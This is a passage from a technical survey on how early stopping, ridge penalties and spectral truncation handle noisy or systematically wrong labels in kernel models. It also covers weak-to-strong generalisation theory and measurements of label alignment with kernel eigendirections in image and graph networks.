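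Early stopping did better than ridge in the two-group example because all the signal lay along the top two directions, so the ideal filter was close to a step. In the rules-and-facts model, the hidden vector has no preferred direction, and the ideal filter has exactly the form of a ridge filter. Wu and colleagues found ridge much worse than gradient descent on targets that are much more concentrated in the top directions than the target in this model.

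Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, reach a similar conclusion for linear regression in high dimensions, where ridge is the best possible benchmark. If gradient descent includes the best ridge penalty, its error gets closer to the benchmark with every step, so there is no reason to stop early. Without the penalty, even the best stopping time reaches the benchmark only in degenerate cases. One such case in the rules-and-facts model is a linear part with a single positive eigenvalue. Training for longer from zero then only rescales the predictions on new inputs and never changes their sign.

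For kernels below the critical angle, the formula for the best ridge strength gives a negative number. A negative ridge would make the model overshoot the training labels, which undoes some of the shrinkage from the private part. Farné and colleagues allow only positive strengths, so that the training problem always has a unique solution. Velikanov and colleagues studied the best filter without this restriction, for eigenvalues and target coefficients that decay as power laws. They found cases in which overshooting is optimal.

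### Where the exact results apply

"Lowest error" here means the lowest among these kernels trained with squared loss. With 10% random labels and 2.2 examples per coordinate, the best of them misclassifies 20.8% of new inputs. Farné and colleagues compare this with the Bayes-optimal error of 20.1%, the lowest that any method could achieve if it knew how the data arise. The gap widens with more data. To leading order, the kernel error shrinks as $(n/d)^{-1/2}$ for any kernel and ridge strength, while the Bayes-optimal error shrinks as $(n/d)^{-1}$. At 100 examples per coordinate, the kernel error is about 3.1% and the Bayes-optimal error about 0.7%.

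Whether interpolation can be optimal also depends on the loss. The hinge loss is zero for examples that the model classifies correctly by a sufficient margin. Farné and colleagues found numerically that, with this loss, the combination of kernel and ridge strength with the lowest error does not memorise all the random labels.

The results also assume that the rule is linear and that the number of examples is proportional to the number of coordinates. With far more examples, different inputs would begin to share the kernel's quadratic and higher-degree functions, which would then no longer act as private features. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová extend the boundary to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others, provided that the hidden vector is not systematically aligned with any of those directions. They do not cover a rule aligned with the directions of greatest variance, which is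 a serious gap because the main explanation for learning from noisy labels is that clean labels line up with the top eigendirections.

Farné and colleagues tested the set-up on real images, using a Gaussian kernel and ridge regression. Images of cats and dogs kept their labels, and a fifth of the training images were cars with random labels. The best kernel width with a tuned ridge differed from the best width for interpolation, whereas in the theory for squared loss the critical kernel is best for both.

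The theory also assumes a fixed kernel, whereas the kernels of real networks change during training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová cite two 2025 analyses of shallow networks that learn their features, one by Han and colleagues and one by Montanari and Urbani. In both, fitting the noisy labels eventually makes predictions worse. A network might still develop a kernel close to the critical one during training, but the theory does not explain how.

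### Early stopping as a passing spectral transition

The signal can also appear in the spectrum of a model's weights and then disappear. In *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026) study a linear model whose weights form a square matrix. The target is a matrix with a single direction $v$, multiplied by a signal strength. The outputs contain random noise, and training starts from random weights. Coeurdoux and colleagues add the weight matrix to its transpose, which makes the eigenvalues real and easier to analyse.

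Noise alone gives a continuous band of eigenvalues. If the signal strength is above a threshold, one eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector points partly along $v$. Below the threshold, the eigenvalue stays inside the band, and the top eigenvector contains no usable information about $v$. This change is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

In their main example, half of the input directions are fast and the other half are slow. The inputs are a tenth as large along the slow directions, so training fits these 100 times more slowly. To fit noise in the outputs from such small inputs, the weights must become ten times as large. The table shows the progress in each group, with the noise relative to its final level in the fast directions:

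| Training time | Target fitted, fast | Noise in weights, fast | Target fitted, slow | Noise in weights, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 0.99 | 5% | 0.49 |
| End of training | 100% | 1 | 100% | 10 |

At time 5, the model has already learned the part of the target in the fast directions, and the slow directions contain little noise. Later, noise in the slow directions widens the band. For a signal of intermediate strength, the separate eigenvalue emerges from the band and later disappears into it. The overlap between its eigenvector and $v$ peaks in between, which gives a best stopping time. If the signal is weak, the eigenvalue never emerges, and if it is strong, the eigenvalue stays outside the band once it has emerged. Coeurdoux and colleagues conjecture these three cases, and their numerical calculations support the conjecture.

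If the model learns all input directions at the same speed, the threshold only falls during training. A signal that has emerged then stays visible, so detecting it doesn't require early stopping. As in the single-eigenvalue case of the rules-and-facts model, early stopping helps only when the directions are learned at different speeds. In that model, all input directions are equivalent in the population, and the differences in speed come from the random sample.

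The threshold also depends on the amount of data. With as many examples as input coordinates, the lowest signal strength that ever becomes visible during training is 1.69. With a hundredth as many examples, it is about 41, because training never changes the weights in most directions, so their random starting values remain as noise.

The window can also occur with more than two speeds. In simulations with input variances drawn from a power law between 0.1 and 5, signals of strength 2 and 3 were visible only for a limited time, while a signal of strength 10 remained visible. In a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation, a separate eigenvalue emerged in both layers at the same time and later disappeared from both.

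Detecting $v$ does not guarantee good predictions, and Coeurdoux and colleagues do not derive the test error from the overlap. A separate eigenvalue also does not always mean that the model has detected $v$. When they trained a small model that uses attention, a building block of language models, separate eigenvalues appeared in one of its weight matrices, but their eigenvectors were perpendicular to $v$.

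## Theory for label errors that are not random

Most of the results so far assume that label errors spread thinly over all the eigendirections. But errors that depend on the class or the input can lie along the same top eigendirections as the clean labels. Training then fits the errors as quickly as the clean labels, and neither early stopping nor a ridge penalty removes them.

### Errors in one group only

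If exactly 40% of the first group's labels in the two-group example are flipped from $+1$ to $-1$ and every label in the second group stays correct, the first group's average label falls from 1 to 0.2. Training fits almost all of this average within two steps, because the pattern that is constant within the group has an eigenvalue of 40.2, while the tail's eigenvalue is 0.2. The model then predicts about 0.2 for all 50 inputs in the group, which has the right sign. Its prediction for the mislabelled inputs falls as $0.2 - 1.2\,g$, where $g$ is the fitted fraction of the tail, and turns negative at step 46. If training stops before then, the model assigns every training input its true class.

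If we flip 60% instead, the average label is $-0.2$, and after a single step the model puts the whole group in the wrong class. From step 46 onwards, it classifies the 20 correctly labelled inputs correctly because it has memorised their labels, which reduces the error on the group's training inputs from 100% to 60%. But the prediction for a new input from this group always has the sign of the group's average label, so the model misclassifies every new input at every stopping time and ridge strength.

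If anything, more data makes this worse. When labels flip independently at a rate of 40%, more than half of the 50 labels are wrong about 6% of the time, and that probability falls toward zero as the group grows. At a rate of 60%, a larger group makes a wrong majority more likely.

With ten classes and one output per class, the same 60% error rate would do less harm if the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine classes, because the true class would still be the most common label in the group.

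Changing the decision threshold can sometimes correct the resulting misclassifications. In the example, the group averages are $-0.2$ and $-1$, so a threshold of $-0.6$ instead of zero classifies every new input correctly. If the two classes flip at rates $p_+$ and $p_-$, their averages are $1-2p_+$ and $-1+2p_-$, and the positive class keeps the higher average as long as $p_+ + p_- < 1$. Choosing the threshold requires knowing the two rates or having some clean labels. The method also requires the flip rate to be the same throughout each class. If each class had one group with 60% wrong labels and one with none, the averages would be 1 and $-0.2$ in the positive class and $-1$ and 0.2 in the negative class, and no threshold would separate them.

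### A mislabelled sub-group

Suppose that ten inputs in the first group form a recognisable sub-group, such as photographs of one breed of cat, and that all ten have the wrong label. The kernel gives them a similarity of 0.9 with one another instead of 0.8. The pattern that separates the sub-group from the rest of its group then has an eigenvalue of 0.92, several times the eigenvalues in the tail. The table compares this case with ten wrong labels scattered across the group.

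| | Scattered | One sub-group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the first group | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Step from which the model reproduces them | 118 | 26 |
| Prediction for a new input of the same kind, at interpolation | 0.60 | $-0.83$ |

The model memorises scattered errors through private features, which do not affect new inputs. But it learns a rule from the sub-group's error and, from step 30, applies that rule to every new member of the sub-group.

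With 10,000 inputs in the same proportions, and a step size reduced to match, the model still learns the sub-group's wrong label by about step 30, but it needs nearly 12,000 steps to reproduce scattered errors. A model stopped early enough to avoid fitting random noise can therefore still learn the whole sub-group error. Stopping before step 26 in the small example would correct the ten labels, but it would also override them if they were right. The labels and the kernel matrix are identical in the two cases, so no training method can treat them differently without further information.

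### Labels written by a weaker model

Systematic errors also arise when another model produces the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. In some settings the student, GPT-4, became more accurate than its teacher, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation.

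A teacher's mistakes are a fixed function of the input, so averaging over more examples does not cancel them. A powerful enough student can reproduce them on new inputs. Whether it does depends on which eigendirections of the student's kernel matrix the mistakes lie along.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that the effect does not need a large language model. They studied a teacher with few features and a student with many, both random-feature models (two-layer networks with a fixed random lower layer and a trained upper one).

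A short calculation shows why the student can win. Suppose the target is a single eigenfunction $\psi$ of the student's kernel, scaled so that its average square is 1. The teacher trains on unlimited correct data, so its only limitation is its small number of features. Its solution $f$ is the projection of $\psi$ onto the functions it can represent. The error of a projection is perpendicular to the projection itself, so if the squared error is $L$, the average of $\psi f$ equals the average of $f^2$, which is $1-L$. Therefore

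$$f = (1-L)\,\psi + \text{other eigenfunctions of total squared size } L - L^2.$$

With $L = 0.1$, the teacher has learned 90% of the target. The missing tenth contributes 0.01 to its squared error, and eigenfunctions absent from the target contribute the other 0.09. A student that fits only the direction of $\psi$ ends with an error of 0.01, a tenth of its teacher's. It cannot do better, because gradient descent from zero approaches the teacher's coefficient of 0.9 and never passes it. For general targets, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the teacher's error.

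This limit applies to squared error. In classification only the sign of the prediction matters, so shrinking the target does no harm. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a classification model in which the teacher's labels are close to random guesses. Depending on the parameters, the student either generalises or also guesses at random.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) relates the student's gain over its teacher to the misfit, the squared distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. If the student is the best fit from a convex set of functions that contains the target, its error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. In the calculation above the misfit is 0.09, so the bound is exactly 0.01. A student that can copy its teacher perfectly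 has no misfit, so the theorem guarantees it no gain, and it has to stop training early to improve on the teacher.

### The window of stopping times

Early stopping works if the target's eigenfunctions have larger eigenvalues than the eigenfunctions that make up the teacher's errors. If the target lies in the span of the first $K$ eigenfunctions, Medvedev and colleagues stop training the student at a time between $1/\lambda_K$ and $1/\lambda_{K+1}$, when it has fitted the first $K$ and little of the rest.

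Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate where the mistakes lie. For a teacher with $m$ features, a threshold $\nu$ solves

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \nu} = m.$$

This is the equation for the threshold $\kappa$ of an interpolating kernel, with the number of features in place of the number of examples. The teacher can represent eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are well above $\nu$, and its mistakes concentrate on eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are near or below $\nu$.

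For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, the student learns polynomials of degree $q$ at a time of order $d^{q+1}$. For a target of degree 2, $d = 100$ and a teacher with $d^3 = 10^6$ ReLU features, the teacher's error is of order $1/d = 0.01$ and the best student's is of order 0.0001. The student learns the target at a time of about $10^6$. The kernel has no eigenfunctions of degree 3, and the student does not learn those of degree 4, which account for most of the teacher's error, until about $10^{10}$. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, but they leave a wide range of times at which to stop training.

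In general, let the teacher have $d^a$ features and the target have degree $q < a$. If the student stops once it has learned all degrees up to $\gamma$, its error is of the order of the teacher's error raised to the power

$$\rho = \frac{3a - q - 2\gamma}{a - q},$$

capped at 2. The student reaches the full squared improvement if $\gamma$ lies between $q$ and the midpoint of $q$ and $a$. Beyond the midpoint the gain shrinks, and once $\gamma$ reaches $a$ it is gone. Oliveira and Paquette also state the full gain for the whole window up to $a$, but that conflicts with this formula, which follows from their expression for the student's variance.

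### Targets with several components

A target that mixes degrees may have no single good stopping time. Oliveira and Paquette study a target that is almost all of degree 2, with a small part of degree 4.

With $d^5$ features, the teacher can learn both parts, and its error is of order $d^{-3}$. If the degree-4 part has squared size of order $d^{-5}$, the student has to train long enough to learn it, and by then it has also fitted the teacher's degree-4 errors. The student's best error is then of order $d^{-5}$, which is the teacher's error to the power $5/3$ rather than its square, $d^{-6}$.

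With only $d^3$ features, the teacher cannot learn any of the degree-4 part of the target. If that part has squared size of order $1/d$, the teacher's error is also of order $1/d$, and the student improves on it by at most a constant factor at any stopping time. A small teacher error is therefore not enough for a large gain. The part of the target that the student has not learned when training stops must be negligible compared with the teacher's error.

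These results depend on formulas that treat the values of the eigenfunctions as normally distributed. Oliveira and Paquette assume this for ReLU networks, and their simulations in up to 28 dimensions match the formulas closely.

### Teachers that learned from noisy data

The teacher discussed so far had perfect data but too few features. A teacher trained on noisy labels can instead make mistakes by fitting too many directions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, analyse this case for eigenvalues and target coefficients that decay as power laws.

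Suppose the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-2}$, the target's coefficients fall as $i^{-1.5}$, and the teacher has a million examples with noise variance 1. Ignoring constants, the best number of directions to learn is about 100, which gives an error of 0.0001. If its ridge penalty is too weak, the teacher might learn 10,000 directions. By the $r/n$ argument it then fits 1% of the noise, so its error is about 0.01. If a student trains on at least 10,000 fresh inputs with this teacher's labels, and its penalty limits it to 100 directions, the error returns to 0.0001.

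The student's error can shrink faster than the teacher's only if the student learns fewer directions than the teacher, by a factor that grows with the amount of data. Even then, the student's error cannot shrink faster than that of the best-tuned teacher. The theorem bounds only the absolute difference between the formula and the actual error, so for errors as small as those in this example, the formula is a conjecture that simulations support.

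Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, find the same pattern in ridge regression with inputs that vary equally in all directions. With 500 coordinates, 2,000 examples and noise variance 1, the teacher's best ridge strength is 0.25 (on a loss averaged over examples). If the teacher uses that strength or more, a student with an ordinary ridge penalty never beats it. If the teacher uses less, a student with more examples than coordinates beats it with any sufficiently small penalty, while a student with fewer examples than coordinates needs a penalty within a certain range, and for some teachers no penalty works. But a student whose penalty is lighter along a direction that correlates with the target, which pretraining might produce, can beat even the best-tuned teacher.

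Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, treat linear regression by stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once. Their guarantee that the student wins has three conditions: both models can represent the whole target, the target lies in the first $k_0$ directions, and there are enough teacher-labelled inputs. The student inherits the teacher's error in full along the $k$ directions it has learned and damps it along the rest. For a teacher trained on $N$ examples, and for eigenvalues that fall as $i^{-2}$ in both models, the student's error is of order

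$$\frac{k}{N} + \left(\frac{k_0}{k}\right)^4 \frac{1}{\sqrt N}.$$

With $N = 10{,}000$ and $k_0 = 10$, the teacher's error is about 0.01. The student's error is lowest at $k \approx 21$, where it is about 0.0026, and it returns to 0.01 if the student trains until $k = 100$. Because $k$ grows with the number of teacher-labelled inputs, a student with very many of them needs a smaller step size.

### Overlap between the two models' features

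A student can also filter out the teacher's noise because its features differ from the teacher's. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, assume that the teacher's features span $d_w$ directions and the student's span $d_s$, with an overlap $d_o$ that ranges from zero to the smaller of the two. If the teacher trains on $n$ noisy labels and the student on $N$ teacher-labelled inputs, then the teacher's error is proportional to $d_w/n$ and the student's to

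$$\frac{d_o}{n} + \frac{d_s}{N}\cdot\frac{d_w - d_o}{n}.$$

The student copies the teacher's noise in the feature directions they share. Noise in the teacher's other directions acts as random label noise for the student and averages out. The student doesn't need early stopping here, because it has no features that could fit the rest of the noise. For example, a teacher with $d_w = 100$ feature directions and a student with $d_s = 20$ might share $d_o = 10$ of them. If the teacher trains on $n = 1{,}000$ noisy labels and the student on $N = 10{,}000$ labels from the teacher, the teacher's error is 0.1 and the student's is 0.0102, in units of the noise variance. If the two models have the same features, the student's error equals the teacher's.

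The analyses therefore make quite different assumptions about the two models:

| Analysis | How the student's spectrum relates to the teacher's | Source of the teacher's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and Paquette | Same kernel in the limit of many features; the student has infinitely many | Too few features |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues | Same kernel in the limit; both have finitely many features | Noise, too few features |
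| Moniri and Hassani, ridge | Same features; the student's penalty may favour one direction | Noise, wrong ridge strength |
| Wu, Zhang and colleagues | Eigenvalues may shrink at different rates; both models can represent the target | Noise |
| Dong and colleagues | Two low-dimensional feature spaces that partly overlap; both nearly represent the target | Noise |

### Directions that the teacher never learned

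Filtering removes errors the teacher added to the target, but it cannot recover parts of the target the teacher missed. Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited teacher-labelled data, a student has a larger error than one trained on true labels if it can represent part of the target that the teacher cannot. The extra error equals the squared size of that part. If the part makes up 10% of the target's squared size, the student's error is higher by that 10%, however long it trains.

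The result assumes that the student starts from zero. Moniri and Hassani give an example of a student that starts from pretrained weights instead. The target is the sum of an easy function of one direction and a hard function of another. After one gradient step, the teacher has learned only the easy direction, but pretraining has already aligned the student's weights with the hard one. One step on the teacher's labels then adds the easy direction to the student and keeps the hard one, though long training on those labels could erase the hard direction.

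Brief training does not always help. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers a student trained first on biased data and then on biased weak labels. A few passes over the weak labels amount to mixing the two sources, and the student generally does not approach the target, even with unlimited data.

### Students trained too long

In Oliveira and Paquette's formula, a student trained indefinitely ends up with the same error as its teacher, because an infinitely wide student can represent all the teacher's mistakes. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) also conclude, from bounds for classification in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that the student should not be trained too much on weak labels. They add that the teacher has to generalise well and give reliable probabilities.

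Validation is harder here than with random noise. Validation labels with random flips still rank models correctly on average, but labels generated by the teacher favour the student that most closely matches the teacher. Choosing the right stopping time therefore requires some labels from a more accurate source.

### Spurious correlations

A spurious correlation links the label to something irrelevant, such as the pasture in most photographs of cows. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study this problem in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* In their regression model, core features determine the label, and group features show whether an input belongs to the majority or to a minority, such as cows on a beach. The teacher and the student can both represent the target exactly, but the teacher mixes the two kinds of features more than the student does.

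The result depends on the minority's share of the teacher's training data and of the student's. The table gives errors on a test set with groups of equal size, in units of the noise variance times the ratio of core features to labelled examples. The minority makes up 40% of the teacher's training data, the groups are far apart (a squared distance of 20 times the variance within a group), and the student has unlimited teacher-labelled inputs.

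| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 2.2 |
| Student, unrelated group features, 40% minority | 1.0 |
| Student, unrelated group features, 10% minority | 2.8 |
| Student, same group features as the teacher, any minority share | 2.2 |

When the shares match, the teacher's mistakes in the group features average out over the student's data. When the shares differ, the average is not zero, and the student fits the remainder in full as if it were a pattern in the core features. More data does not help. If the two models represent the groups in the same way, the student reproduces the spurious correlation exactly and does no better than the teacher.

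Liu, Dong and Lei also tested pretrained image models on four datasets with such imbalances. When the teacher had trained on imbalanced data, the student outperformed the teacher if the student's data had the same imbalance, and the gain shrank as they made the student's data more balanced. They then retrained each student on the inputs where it was most confident, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less heavily. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and needed no group labels.

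## Measurements of where clean labels and noise fall

Early stopping, ridge penalties and truncation work well when clean labels lie mostly along the top eigendirections and label errors mostly do not. The mathematics does not guarantee this for photographs or citation networks, so several groups have measured it by projecting labels onto the eigenvectors of kernel matrices computed from real data.

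### An image network before and after training

In 2019, Oymak and colleagues measured where clean and noisy labels fall among the kernel matrix's eigendirections for ResNet-20, a standard image-recognition network with about 270,000 parameters. They used 9,999 CIFAR-10 photographs of cars, aeroplanes and birds. The network has one output for each of the three classes, so its kernel matrix has 29,997 eigendirections, and they counted the 50 with the largest eigenvalues as the top. To stay close to the theory, they trained with squared loss and removed batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers. One run used the original labels, and in another they changed half of the labels to a different class chosen at random.

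They report the share of the label vector's length that lies along the top directions. Squaring it gives the alignment.

| Training labels | Kernel | Share of length | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Before training | 0.724 | 52% |
| Clean | After training | 0.987 | 97% |
| Half wrong | Before training | 0.587 | 34% |
| Half wrong | After training | 0.751 | 56% |

Each label is a list of three numbers, with a 1 for the photograph's class and a 0 for the other two. It is the sum of the constant list $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, which is the same for every photograph, and a remainder, the class part, which depends on the class. The constant list makes up a third of the label's squared length, or 0.577 of its length. A top space that contains it therefore reaches at least 0.577 with any labels, even random ones, so 0.577 is the baseline for these figures. If the top 50 directions contain the constant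 list, they hold 29% of the class part before training on clean labels and 96% afterwards.

With half the labels wrong, a photograph of a bird is labelled "bird" with probability 0.5 and given each of the other two labels with probability 0.25. The expected label, $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$, makes up 37.5% of the label's squared length (0.612 of its length), and the rest is noise. Fifty directions that do not depend on the noise should hold about $50/29{,}997$, or 0.17%, of the noise's squared length. If they also hold 29% of the expected label's class part, as they did with clean labels, their share of the labels' length before training should be 0.588. The measured share is 0.587, which is consistent with noise spread evenly over all the directions at the start of training.

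After training, the share is 0.751. If the noise were spread evenly over all directions, the share would be at most 0.613, even with the whole expected label in the top 50 directions. The top directions of the trained network must therefore depend on which labels were wrong. If they contain the whole expected label, they also hold about 30% of the noise, roughly 180 times what an even spread would give them. High alignment after training on noisy labels can therefore mean that the network has built the errors into its top directions.

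The measured alignment is also too low for the theorem of Oymak and colleagues to be useful here. The theorem's bound is vacuous when alignment is 75% or less, and alignment before training is only 52% even with clean labels.

With half the labels wrong, the error on clean test images was lowest at about epoch 100 of 800 and then rose steadily. Oymak and colleagues split the test error using the network's eigendirections at epoch 100. After that point, the error along the top directions stayed stable, and the rise came from the tail. With clean labels, the error fell in both the top directions and the tail throughout training. These results fit the calculation for a fixed kernel. However, the network had already trained on the wrong labels by epoch 100, so its top directions may have differed from those it started with.

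### How the kernel changes during training

The rise in alignment depends on the training method. When Oymak and colleagues replaced plain stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, the share of the clean labels' length along the top directions rose from 0.702 to 0.997. After 100 epochs with Adam, the squared residual along the top directions was below 0.04% of the initial squared residual, compared with about 1% for plain gradient descent.

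Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, varied the step size. They trained a four-layer network and a small vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches) on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, labelled $\pm 1$. Their main measure is the kernel-target alignment

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\|y\|^2\, \|K\|_F},$$

where $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It is large when the labels lie along directions with large eigenvalues. In the two-group example, it is 0.71 for clean labels and 0.26 when 20% of the labels are wrong.

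For each network, every run started from the same weights and stopped at about the same training loss. Runs with larger steps ended with a higher kernel-target alignment, and more of the label vector lay along the leading eigenvectors. The timing suggests that this gain comes from periods when the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is falling. Training with a fixed kernel needs a step size below $2/\lambda_1$. In a real network, $\lambda_1$ tends to grow until it reaches 2 divided by the step size and then fluctuates around that value, a state called the edge of stability. Over one stretch of 48 steps in the four-layer network, the alignment rose by 0.057 during the 12 steps in which $\lambda_1$ was falling, and dropped by 0.015 during the other 36. The vision transformer showed the same staircase pattern.

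Jiang and colleagues changed the step size while keeping the data and starting weights fixed, which is good evidence that the step size affects the alignment. However, these runs used the original labels. A network trained with larger steps on noisy labels might align its top directions with the errors too, as ResNet-20 did.

Marreddy and Liu found that squared label projections stayed proportional to squared eigenvalues throughout training, in both a five-layer convolutional network and a five-layer fully connected one. The squared projection of the residual was proportional to the eigenvalue itself. Using this second relation, they closely predicted the training loss of a convolutional network on 1,000 images, while the usual bound based on the smallest eigenvalue was almost flat.

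Under the first relation, when the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 100, the squared projection of the clean labels falls by a factor of 10,000. Random flips add the same expected amount along every direction, so with noisy labels the squared projections should level off at small eigenvalues. Marreddy and Liu used the original labels and averaged over batches of 100 images. Each batch has only 100 eigendirections, so their measurements cannot resolve the long tail of the full training set.

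Pretrained models may change much less than networks trained from scratch. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) compared the kernel of the language model LLaMA 3-8B before and after fine-tuning on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no reading questions. The similarity between the two kernels had a median of 0.980 and exceeded 0.95 in every layer and text position tested. A similarity of 1 means that the kernels are the same up to scale. But this measure depends mostly on the large eigenvalues. In the two-group example, deleting all 98 tail directions from the kernel would leave a similarity of 0.9994 to the original. A score of 0.98 therefore does not show whether fine-tuning changed the tail, where a model fits most random errors.

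### Clean labels on citation graphs

Wang and Yang projected the clean labels of three citation networks onto the eigenvectors of the kernel of features that their graph network had learned without labels. They set the number of top eigenvectors to 20% of the number of nodes or the number of features, whichever was smaller. The reported share of the signal in these top eigenvectors was 0.844 on Cora, 0.809 on Citeseer and 0.784 on PubMed. Artificial label noise spread fairly evenly over all the eigenvectors. If it were perfectly even, the top eigenvectors would hold at most 20% of it.

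The plot's caption defines the share as the square root of a sum of squares, but the numbers make sense only as a plain sum. The label vectors of different classes do not overlap, so a single eigenvector can hold at most $1/C$ of the signal averaged over $C$ classes. The square root of the sum of squares is therefore at most $1/\sqrt C$, which is 0.58 for PubMed's three classes and less for the other two graphs.

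The constant part makes up $1/C$ of the average signal here, or 14% on Cora, 17% on Citeseer and 33% on PubMed. If it lies in the top space, the top directions hold about 82%, 77% and 68%, respectively, of the part that distinguishes the classes, which is still far more than an even spread would give.

Wang and Yang designed the penalty on tail eigenvalues, described earlier, to use this pattern. Cross-validation always left 10% to 30% of the maximum number of directions unpenalised. The table compares their method with a plain graph convolutional network, which averages features over neighbouring nodes, and with GRAND+, a method for graphs with few labels that matches theirs on clean labels. Under class-dependent noise, labels flip only between similar classes.

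| Graph | Method | Clean labels | 40% symmetric flips | 40% class-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Plain network | 81.5% | 63.6% | 54.7% |
| Cora | GRAND+ | 85.8% | 68.2% | 57.0% |
| Cora | Low-rank penalty | 85.8% | 71.3% | 58.9% |
| Citeseer | Plain network | 70.3% | 50.1% | 47.5% |
| Citeseer | GRAND+ | 75.6% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| Citeseer | Low-rank penalty | 75.7% | 58.1% | 52.0% |
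| PubMed | Plain network | 79.0% | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| PubMed | GRAND+ | 84.5% | 62.4% | 61.0% |
| PubMed | Low-rank penalty | 84.5% | 64.5% | 63.7% |

At 40% noise, the method beat the best competing method by 1.6 to 2.8 points on these graphs. Its lead over the plain network was 1.6 to 3.4 points larger under symmetric flips than with clean labels, but no larger under class-dependent flips. We would expect this if class-dependent errors lie partly along the top directions, where the penalty cannot remove them. The comparison with GRAND+ is less clear, because the low-rank method lost less accuracy than GRAND+ under both kinds of noise.

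The methods in the table differ in more than the penalty. *Diffusion on Graph* isolates the penalty's effect better by training the same graph network with and without a low-rank penalty. The added noise came from artificial nodes that a generative model produced, not from flipped labels. Without the penalty, accuracy on Cora and Citeseer rose until there were about three times as many artificial nodes as real labelled ones, then fell sharply. With the penalty, accuracy was higher throughout and more stable.

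Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), from the same group, studied a third kind of noise in *RGDM*, changes that an attacker makes to the graph. They found that the leading eigendirections hold more information about labels than about these changes. They present this as an observation about the kernels they tested and warn that a higher rank can be useful on graphs where neighbouring nodes often belong to different classes.

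### Noisy labels on frozen image features

If the features are fixed, we can remove tail directions and measure the effect on accuracy. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, did this with three image networks pretrained on ImageNet. They froze each network, computed its features for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept only the first $d$ principal components. For centred features, these components correspond to the top $d$ eigendirections of the kernel matrix, so this is hard truncation. They then trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the truncated features, using labels with symmetric noise.

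The first 40 components held 98.9% of the class signal for ResNet-18, 98.5% for VGG-16 and 98.7% for EfficientNet-B0. Between 9 and 11 components were enough to hold 90% of it. This is close to the minimum, because the centres of ten equally common classes span nine directions once the features have mean zero.

These percentages overstate how well the labels align with the top components. Wang and Zhang measure class signal by the squared distance of the class averages from the overall average along each component. This equals the squared label projection multiplied by the eigenvalue, so it favours the top components. Even random labels would put about 71% of the class signal in the first 60 components of ResNet-18, because those components hold 70.8% of the variance. The tail also contains useful information, because with clean labels the probes on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 did best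 when they used all the components.

At 40% label noise, truncation raised the EfficientNet-B0 probe's accuracy on clean test images from 49.0% with all 1,280 components to 85.0% with the best number, about 60. The corresponding gains were 12.7 points for ResNet-18 and 12.8 for VGG-16. With clean labels, the EfficientNet-B0 probe reached 88.8%.

The $r/n$ argument roughly explains why noise harmed EfficientNet-B0 most. Its probe can fit up to $1{,}280/5{,}000$, or 26%, of the noise, while a probe on the 512 components of ResNet-18 can fit about 10% and one on 60 components can fit 1.2%. These percentages are only a guide, because the argument assumes squared loss but the probes used cross-entropy. None of the probes is overparameterised, because none has enough features to fit arbitrary labels on 5,000 images.

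Wang and Zhang also projected the features onto the same number of random directions. Like truncation, this limits how much noise the probe can fit, but it ignores the order of the eigenvalues. Random projection gave 40% to 75% of the gain from truncation, so much of the improvement came from having fewer directions, and the rest from choosing the top ones.

A further comparison used 4,000 noisy labels for training and 1,000 clean ones to choose the number of components, the strength of a penalty on large weights, or both. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images.

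| Features | Wrong labels | All components, default penalty | Chosen components, default penalty | Chosen components, tuned penalty | All components, tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 72.2% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 40% | 61.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 69.1% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 40% | 58.2% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20% | 69.9% | 85.4% | 86.0% | 87.4% |
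| EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 50.2% | 84.1% | 85.3% | 85.9% |

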